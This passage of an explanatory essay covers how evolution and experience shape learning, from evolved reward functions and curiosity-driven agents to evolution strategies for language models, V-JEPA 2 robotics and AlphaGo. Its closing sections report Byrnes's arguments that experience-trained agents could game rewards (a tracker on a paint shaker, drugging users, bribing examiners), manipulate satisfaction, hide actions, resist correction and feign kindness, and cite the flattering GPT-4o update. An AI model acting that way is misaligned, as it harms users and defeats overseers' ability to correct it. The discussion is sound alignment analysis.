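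A thousand organisms with a thousand trials each can make a million guesses per generation, about as many as there are combinations, so learning doesn't reduce the number of trials the search needs here. But a guess takes far fewer resources than growing a new organism.

### Where rewards come from

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms recognise the useful combination when they find it. Real animals need something inborn, such as pain, hunger or a liking for sweetness, to recognise what is useful.

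In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991), David Ackley and Michael Littman let such a signal evolve in simulated creatures that lived among plants, predators and obstacles. Each creature inherited one network that rated how good its situation was and stayed fixed for life, and another that chose its actions and could learn. When the rating improved after an action, the creature became more likely to repeat that action.

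The creatures died if they starved or were eaten and reproduced if they gathered enough energy, without anyone scoring their behaviour. A creature whose genes made it like predators would learn to approach them and would probably leave no descendants. Populations that could both learn and evolve tended to survive longest. Those that could only learn did better than those that could only evolve, even though the learners' inherited judgements were random and selection never improved them. Ackley and Littman suggested that a good sense of what to seek is easier to find by chance than good behaviour itself.

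Singh, Lewis and Barto made the division of labour precise in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Let $F(h)$ be the fitness of a complete life history $h$. The best reward function is

$$R^* = \arg\max_R \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h) \mid \text{the agent learns from } R\right]$$

The agent has no access to the fitness function $F$ and learns from the reward function $R$ throughout its life. An outer search, which stands in for evolution, compares the fitness that different reward functions lead to.

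In one experiment, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one place and water in another. Its fitness is the time it spends not hungry, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. The best reward function penalized thirst, even though thirst isn't part of the fitness measure. An agent rewarded only for eating can learn that drinking matters only from its delayed effect on eating. In another experiment, food became available in boxes only late in life, and the best reward function encouraged agents to open boxes long before that, which looked much like play.

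The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested to Patel that evolution built different loss functions for different brain areas, and that these turn on at different stages of development. If so, the genome provides something like a curriculum, but most of what the brain learns still comes from experience.

An evolved reward only has to work in the environment where selection shaped it. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain and AI safety, imagines a designer, Ev, who created humans 100,000 years ago. She wanted them to leave descendants, so she gave them a liking for sugar and sex. When she returns today, she finds them eating ice cream and using contraception. They still follow the rewards she gave them, but those rewards no longer produce the results she wanted. A reward model has the same weakness when training moves a language model away from the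 kinds of answers the reward model learned to score.

### Is pretraining a kind of evolution?

Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". Both give a learner a great deal before it starts to learn from rewards, and pretraining is the version engineers can carry out. But he thinks developers are building "ghosts" that imitate people's documents, whereas evolution produced animals.

Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, but said that during pretraining a model picks up facts and also develops internal procedures, such as the ability to continue a pattern from examples in its prompt. He suspects that models rely too much on the facts, and would like to remove some of them and keep the procedures.

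Others compare training to what a single animal learns in its lifetime. The argument is mostly about the "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when AI systems suddenly become capable in many fields while the methods that kept their behaviour acceptable stop working. People who expect this often cite human history, in which brains shaped by slow natural selection produced science within a few thousand years.

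Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the acceleration in human progress to culture, which let people pass on more of what they learned. Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only genes carry improvements forward. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one. Once culture preserved even a ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge could accumulate about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI developers don't run billions of learning steps and then delete the result, so Pope sees no similar speedup available to AI.

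Pope's figure treats one brain update and one generation of selection as equally informative. In MacKay's model, a generation could gain 4,000 bits if the genome has 100 million positions. If that is right and a brain update provides one bit, culture's lead would shrink to a factor of about 30. Pope expects a brain update to be more informative than a generation of selection, so his conclusion depends on which account of selection is right.

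Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied that animals already had other ways to pass on information, including imitation, chemical signals and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. If a wider channel was so valuable, it is odd that it went unused for so long. He thinks culture may instead have started a second evolutionary search, in which ideas compete and spread across many brains. If so, the crucial step could have been a small discovery, and something similar could happen with AI. But the older channels carry far less information than speech, so their existence doesn't refute Pope's explanation.

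The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a more general objection. He argued that if human abilities had grown slowly and steadily, that would be a reason to worry less about a sudden jump in AI, so the jump that did happen must be some reason to worry more. Pope answered that evidence supports a theory only if the theory makes that evidence more likely. He considers the human jump almost inevitable once culture existed, whether or not learning systems generally tend to jump.

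Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete. Progress requires people to generate and transmit ideas, select the good ones, and build on them. Pope's argument mainly covers generating and transmitting ideas. In Byrnes's preferred comparison, the genome corresponds to the program that trains an AI system, a lifetime of learning corresponds to the training run, and evolution corresponds to researchers adjusting the program between runs.

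Comparing the genome to a training program fits the genomic bottleneck better than Karpathy's comparison of evolution to pretraining. A training program is tiny compared with the trained model, as a genome is compared with a brain, while pretraining adjusts every parameter directly. But pretraining does resemble evolution in that, after either one, learning from rewards doesn't have to start from random behaviour.

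### Why people need so little data

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person who hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Even 10 trillion is 50,000 times the human figure. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel estimates that self-driving systems have needed at least a thousand times as much data as the teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience.

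Patel argues that the genome is too small for evolution to have worked like a very long pretraining run. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, which is right for a file with one byte per letter, but its information content is at most 750 megabytes. Leading models take up terabytes. He concludes that evolution more likely found good loss functions and settings for learning, and that the brain acquires its equivalent of trained parameters during life.

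This rules out an inherited store of detailed knowledge, but not a large contribution from evolution. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, a few correct genes made a hopeless search easy. A compact rule for what to attend to, or what counts as surprising, could greatly reduce the experience a learner needs without containing any of the knowledge that experience provides.

Sensory data is another possible explanation. Patel estimates that including sight, sound and the other senses would bring the data from a childhood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, still well below what a language model is trained on. People born blind or deaf miss much of this data and are just as intelligent, so the quantity of sensory data can't be essential.

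Size might matter too, since the brain has perhaps 20 times as many synapses as a leading model has parameters, and larger models learn more from each token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues measured the trade-off in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the "Chinchilla" paper. They fitted the loss of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

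with $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. When a developer divides computing between size and data in the best way, the middle term is $\beta/\alpha = 0.82$ times the last one. An infinitely large model would eliminate the middle term, so the last term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. The data could then shrink by a factor of $1.82^{1/0.28}$, or about 9. That agrees with Patel's rough figure of 10, and leaves most of the gap unexplained. The formula describes one family of models and learning methods, so it doesn't limit what a different method could do.

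People rely heavily on prior knowledge when they take on a new task. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), had people play a simple platform game that normally took them about two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that ladders, keys and enemies were no longer recognisable, the game took more than 20 minutes. The experiment can't separate the knowledge people inherited from what they learned as children.

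A fair comparison would therefore use a model that has already had general training. Such models can pick up some tasks from a few examples in a prompt. But Patel points out that developers still collect work from hundreds of experts to train a model in one professional skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. Models need some of their data because they cover more subjects than any person knows, but that can't explain why adding one more skill takes so much expert work. Evolution probably explains part of the difference because it produced a better learner, but nobody has shown how large that part is or which features of the brain are responsible.

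### Evolution as an engineering method

Engineers can run selection with any measure of fitness they choose. In interactive evolution, a person's choices serve as that measure. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), Richard Dawkins popularised the idea with a program that drew branching figures and bred new ones from whichever the user picked. On *Picbreeder*, a website that Secretan, Beato and colleagues presented in 2008, visitors bred pictures and could continue from one another's results.

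This is a very simple form of human feedback. Choosing one of 16 pictures on a screen provides at most four bits of information, and users get tired after a few dozen screens. But people can spot promising pictures that no formula would score highly. Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), took pictures that *Picbreeder* users had bred and tried to evolve them again automatically, using similarity to the finished picture as fitness. The runs mostly failed, even with far more generations. The earlier pictures that led to a finished one often looked nothing like it, and users had kept them because they were interesting in their own right.

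With an automatic score, engineers can use evolution strategies. They make $N$ copies of a model, add random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to the parameters of each, and let every copy attempt the task. If $z_i$ is how far copy $i$ scores above or below the average, in standard deviations, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i\, \varepsilon_i$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. The model moves towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt. GRPO varies the tokens a model writes and works backwards through the network to find which parameters to change. Evolution strategies vary the parameters directly, so they need only scores.

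Salimans, Ho and colleagues showed in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that evolution strategies can train a system quickly when run on many machines at once. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores. On Atari games, however, the method typically needed 3 to 10 times as much data as gradient-based reinforcement learning.

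In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 noisy copies of the model per update. The method had seemed unworkable for models this large, because a random direction among a billion parameters has almost nothing in common with the best one. On the number puzzle Countdown, it beat the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO for every Qwen and Llama model they tried. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored about 14%, compared with less than 1% under reinforcement learning. Results also varied less between runs, and the models were less prone to exploit flaws in the reward.

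Thirty scores are too few to identify a good value for each of a billion parameters. Evolution more likely works because many small changes to a pretrained model improve its answers. This fits the finding that training only 13 numbers can raise a model's maths score.

Later results are more mixed. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues reduced the computation needed to generate and apply the noise, which sped up training of billion-parameter models about a hundredfold when many copies of the model were used. Their method was competitive with GRPO on reasoning, but not clearly better. They also pretrained a small language model from scratch using prediction loss as the fitness measure, which shows that selection can train a model on text too, though far less efficiently than gradients do. *Evolutionary Strategies Lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in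 LLMs* (2026) found scores close to GRPO's on maths and reasoning for a similar amount of computation, but the models trained by evolution lost much more of their earlier abilities. The evolutionary updates were far larger and changed many more parameters, including ones unrelated to the task.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) evolves programs instead of parameters. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and proposes changes, an automatic test scores the results, and the system keeps a varied set of good programs for the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dated from 1969. It also improved scheduling in Google's data centres, recovering 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

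AlphaEvolve's mutations come from a model that has learned from a vast amount of human code, whereas natural mutations arise regardless of whether they help. The model's knowledge wasn't enough by itself, because results got worse when the developers removed the evolutionary loop and kept asking for changes to the original program. Evolution also didn't replace gradient descent. For the matrix problem, AlphaEvolve started from a program that searched for solutions by gradient descent, and it evolved a better way to run that search.

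## What can be learned from experience that no human grades?

A genome can't contain a map of the place where an animal is born, so the animal has to learn its surroundings from experience. Some experience carries no reward and teaches the learner only which events follow which. Other experience includes a reward from the world, such as a meal or a won game, without anyone judging how the learner got it.

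### A maze learned without food

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze, one trial a day. One group found food at the end every time, another never did, and the last found none until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12, after a single rewarded trial, the last group did as well as the rats that had found food every day, and continued to do so afterwards.

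One meal can't have taught the rats the route. The maze had 14 left-or-right choices, so the route takes 14 bits to specify, and food at the end doesn't show which of the day's turns were right. The rats must have learned the layout while they wandered unrewarded, and used it once they had a reason to hurry. Tolman used the term "latent learning" for learning that doesn't yet show in behaviour. Early behaviourists had equated learning with a change in behaviour, and the result cast doubt on both that view and the importance they gave to reinforcement (Ormrod, 2008).

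The rats may have had motives other than food, since leaving the maze could have been a mild reward and rats explore new places anyway. But the food mostly revealed an ability they already had, much as solved examples in a prompt helped GPT-3 answer trivia questions using facts it had already learned.

### Children who get few corrections

The psychologists Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon (1970) looked for something like grades in recordings of parents talking with young children. They found that parents approved or disapproved of what a child said mainly according to whether it was true. When one girl said "Mama isn't boy, he a girl", her mother agreed. A parent corrected a grammatical sentence about a Walt Disney programme because the child had the wrong day.

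Later researchers replied that parents often rephrase a faulty sentence without objecting to it. A child says "He goed home", and the parent answers "Yes, he went home." This is a very weak grade. If parents rephrase 20% of ungrammatical sentences and 12% of grammatical ones, and half of the child's sentences contain an error, then knowing whether a parent rephrased a sentence gives about 0.009 bits of information on whether it was correct. The child would have to say more than a hundred sentences to gain one bit.

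But the rephrased sentence also gives the child the right word just after they have used the wrong one, so it is a demonstration like those an expert supplies in DAgger. Such replies weaken the claim that children get no help with grammar, but not the claim that they learn it largely without grades. Language models can learn grammar just by predicting text, though they train on vastly more words than a child hears.

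Children also have to connect words to things. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues tested how much of this a fairly generic neural network could learn from 61 hours of recordings. The recordings came from a camera that a boy named Sam wore on his head at various times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. If he was awake for 12 hours a day, they covered less than 1% of his waking life in that period.

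One part of the network turned single video frames into lists of numbers, and another did the same for transcripts of what people said to Sam. Training moved a frame's list closer to the list for the words when both came from the same moment, and farther away when they didn't. Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words* notes that nobody labelled the objects in the frames. When someone says "ball", the word could refer to the ball, the grass or the dog, but over many uses of the word, the ball is in view more consistently than the grass or the dog.

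The network learned many of the words for things in Sam's daily life and could match them to images it hadn't seen. Brenden Lake, the study's senior author, told Scientific American that current models get more input than they need to generalise in a meaningful way. That seems right for naming visible objects, but the study provides less evidence about verbs or grammar. The network also had the advantage of speech that people had already transcribed, whereas a baby hears a continuous stream of sound.

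### Practising out of curiosity

Sam decided where to look, and the network received only the results. In curiosity-driven learning, a program chooses its own actions and gets a reward for whatever it fails to predict:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is what the program sees, $a_t$ is its action, and $\phi$ turns the next view into a compact set of features, which the network $f$ predicts. The reward comes from the program's own prediction errors and involves no task. As $f$ improves, familiar situations stop yielding reward, so the program has to look elsewhere.

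In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained programs this way in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games. The programs didn't learn from the score. The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, because in a game such as Breakout, a reward just for staying alive is enough to produce a high score.

The curious program scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games when it used the better of two kinds of features. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict, while losing the last life brings back the familiar starting wall. A program that seeks surprises therefore learns to keep the ball in play. In Super Mario Bros., a program that practised in 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels,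 found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When a curious program controlled each side in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

In some games, curiosity did no better than random play, which is a low standard. Burda and colleagues also suspect that games make the method look more effective than it is, because designers arrange them so that a player who seeks out new things makes progress. The levels therefore already contain a good deal of human teaching.

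Curiosity is also known to draw programs toward noise. Each roll of a die carries $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits of surprise even for a perfect predictor, while an empty corridor soon offers none. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms with a single reward at the far end. A program that learned only from that reward never found it, but with curiosity added, the program usually learned to reach it every time. When they gave the program a television it could switch to a random channel, learning slowed drastically, although some programs still reached the reward consistently after much longer training.

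### From video to a robot arm

One way to reduce the effect of noise is to have a model predict only the predictable parts of its input. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video. The model had to predict features of hidden parts of each clip instead of their pixels. These features can capture the path of a moving object without recording the position of every leaf on a tree.

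The network could predict perfectly by giving every video the same features, but those features would be useless. To prevent this, the targets come from a slowly changing copy of the network that the loss doesn't adjust directly.

Watching video doesn't teach a model what its own actions do, so the researchers froze the video network and trained a second one, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The second network learned to predict the features of the next view from the current view and a movement. People had steered the arm by remote control, but the network got no rewards, task descriptions or labels showing which attempts had succeeded.

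To use the system, a person supplies a picture of the desired result, with features $z_g$. The system then looks for the actions that minimise

$$\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $P$ is the predicted outcome of the actions $a_{1:T}$, given the arm's position $s$ and the features $z$ of the current view. In the main comparison it planned one action at a time. It tried 800 random movements, kept those with predicted outcomes closest to the picture, and sampled new movements around them, for ten rounds. The arm made the chosen movement and the process started again, at 16 seconds per movement.

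Assran and colleagues compared it with Octo, a robot model they had trained further to copy the operators' movements. Each figure covers 20 attempts, split between two labs that do not appear in the robot recordings.

| Task | Octo (copying) | V-JEPA 2 (planning) |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
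| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

The goal picture gives the system a use for what it has already learned, roughly as food did for Tolman and Honzik's rats. Learning to predict also makes better use of failures than imitation does. A recording of the arm dropping a cup is a bad example to copy, but it shows what happens when the gripper opens.

The researchers still helped in two ways. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. For the pick-and-place tasks, they also supplied two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination, so the system never had to plan the whole task.

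A successor did not use those pictures. For *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of activity from 12 kinds of robot. Given only a picture of the final result, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting and 27% at picking up an object and placing it. The last figure is well below V-JEPA 2's, probably because the model had to work out the intermediate steps itself. $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that follows written instructions, succeeded in 53% of attempts at pick-and-place but 5% at grasping, and never completed a lift. Zholus and colleagues suspect its training data rarely used verbs such as "lift". They treat this comparison only as context, because the models differed in their training and in how people specified the goal.

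In simulation, models learned to control the arm without rewards, and their abilities appeared in a regular order as training used more computation. They could move the arm to a given pose after about $10^{20}$ operations, and do so while holding an object after $3 \times 10^{20}$. Reaching around an obstacle took about $10^{21}$, and pushing an object towards a target about $10^{22}$.

More computing wasn't enough by itself. At first, larger models were often no better than smaller ones at getting around the obstacle. The researchers had trained them to predict only two steps ahead from their own predictions. When they raised this to ten steps late in training, performance improved steadily with computing. Like the copier, a model that will have to build on its own mistakes needs to be trained on them.

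### Games that score themselves

DeepMind's Go programs learned from winning and losing, which no human has to grade, and they allow an unusually clean test of whether human examples help. AlphaGo first learned to predict experts' moves from about 30 million positions in human games. It then improved by playing against versions of itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

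In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go without using any human games, starting from random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network to imitate human players. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but within a day AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player. AlphaZero then applied nearly the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi.

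A result that carries at most about one bit per game seems far too little to teach all this. The method gets much more from each game by looking ahead. For every position, a network gives each possible move $a$ a probability $p_a$ and predicts the result as $v$. The program uses these to search through possible continuations, and $\pi_a$ is the share of the search that went to move $a$. If $z$ is the final result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training lowers

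$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and spends 60% of its effort there. The loss pushes the probability from 10% towards 60%. A game of 200 moves therefore provides 200 such corrections as well as its result. This resembles on-policy distillation, except that the teacher is the same network with time to think, so it improves along with the student.

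The rules of Go make this possible. They specify exactly what each move does, so a computer can look ahead without error and practise quickly. If those 4.9 million games had each taken an hour on a real board, they would have lasted about 560 years. The rules also determine who won, and because winning is the whole aim, the score measures exactly what the developers wanted. The program plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent is exactly the right strength. A later program, MuZero, learned its own model of the game for looking ahead, but it still relied on a perfect simulator for practice and results. In Absolute Zero, a Python interpreter fills a similar role.

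Few real tasks come with all this. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) reports a discussion in which the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad considered letting such a program steer the magnets of the Large Hadron Collider, a job that people do now. One mistake could send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Her colleague Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and nearly free, as in Go, but even harmless experiments on a physical system take time and money. David Silver, who had led the AlphaGo work, agreed that the method suits problems where a system can learn from small mistakes before it makes big ones.

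### The era of experience

Silver nevertheless expects learning of this kind to spread far beyond games. In the 2025 preprint *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue that AI is about to move from human data to data that systems generate by acting. They say that human data good enough to improve a strong system is running out, and that new theorems and technologies aren't in it anyway.

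Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton object to human grades because an expert usually judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences. An expert can approve a cake recipe by reading it, but someone who has eaten the cake knows whether it was good. If the expert undervalues a strategy, the system can't learn that it works. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure consequences, such as exam results for a language tutor, carbon dioxide levels for a climate project, or sleep and resting heart rate for a health assistant. A person's report that the cake tasted good also counts, so their proposal still allows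 human opinion once the consequences are known.

They also expect systems to learn continuously over months or years, and to reason in ways that don't imitate human thought. They point out that a system trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and only experiments could have corrected it.

In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton made the stronger objection that language models imitate people, and so learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. V-JEPA 2's robot model is closer to what he has in mind, because it predicts what follows from an action and can compare the prediction with the result. A base language model's training data includes reports of other people's experiments, but its training has no step in which the model acts and checks its prediction against the result.

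The objection is weaker for later stages of training. A model that writes a program and learns from whether the tests pass is learning from consequences, even if somebody else wrote the tests. The recent proofs of long-open conjectures also weaken the prediction that imitating people sets a ceiling. They came from systems built on language models, so learning from human text first evidently doesn't prevent a system from going beyond what people know. In this respect the systems are more like AlphaProof, which began with human proofs, than AlphaZero, which began with no human data. Starting without human data worked in Go because even random play produces a winner, whereas random text hardly ever produces a proof.

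Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to build such systems at his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence. The company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). By September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder, four of them from DeepMind. It plans to run on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips at Google Cloud, and *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes it as an "anti-LLM" developer that wants to build "superlearners". The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it isn't evidence that the method works outside simulators.

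### Who chooses the reward?

Silver and Sutton recognise that a system which pursues one fixed measurement wouldn't do what its users want, so they propose using a neural network as the reward function. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, then adjust the combination based on how satisfied the user is. They write that a little human data could in this way guide a great deal of learning that happens without human involvement.

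Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but thinks the proposal for steering it would fail. A system rewarded for the user's step count could attach the step tracker to a paint shaker, one rewarded for sleep could drug the user, and one rewarded for a Spanish exam result could bribe the examiner. Byrnes argues that letting the user adjust the mix of rewards doesn't help if every mix has such a flaw.

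An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The reward is $w \times \text{steps} + (1 - w) \times \text{sleep}$, and the user's feedback can set $w$ anywhere from 0 to 1.

| What the system does | Recorded steps (thousands) | Recorded sleep (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Coaches the user well | 9 | 7.5 |
| Puts the tracker on a paint shaker by day | 60 | 7.5 |
| Drugs the user | 3 | 11 |

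The user cannot make good coaching the best choice by adjusting $w$, because the paint shaker beats it whenever $w$ is above zero and drugging the user beats it when $w$ is zero.

In practice, the user would notice the paint shaker and complain, and the developers could add another measurement. Silver and Sutton rely on this kind of gradual correction. They argue that signs of human concern could change a harmful reward before it did much damage, but add that "there is no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes accepts that such corrections work today, but expects them to fail once a system can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle and hide what it is doing or prevent anyone from changing it.

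Rewarding a system for user satisfaction does not solve the problem, because the system can also raise satisfaction through pressure or deception. The flattering GPT-4o update, trained partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, was a mild example. Users could see the flattery, and OpenAI could withdraw the update. If a system acts on its own for months, users may not be able to see the manipulation, and the developer may not be able to withdraw the system.

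Byrnes also gives a reason to value human data even if it limits ability. He argues that when a language model behaves kindly, it is mostly because it learned from the writing of people, most of whom are kind to some degree. An agent that learned only from rewards would not have this influence. He expects it to be indifferent to people unless its reward function made their welfare matter, and says that nobody yet knows how to write such a function.

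His most alarming conclusion is that such an agent would almost certainly only pretend to be kind. This rests on argument, since nobody has built such an agent with the abilities he describes. It also applies less clearly to current models, which learn from human text first and from consequences afterwards. But his narrower point holds for any system that learns from signals in the world. A sensor can measure a user's heart rate, but it can't determine whether a lower one is worth an hour of exercise a day. Someone has to make that judgement, notice when the measurement no longer reflects it, and still be able to change the reward.
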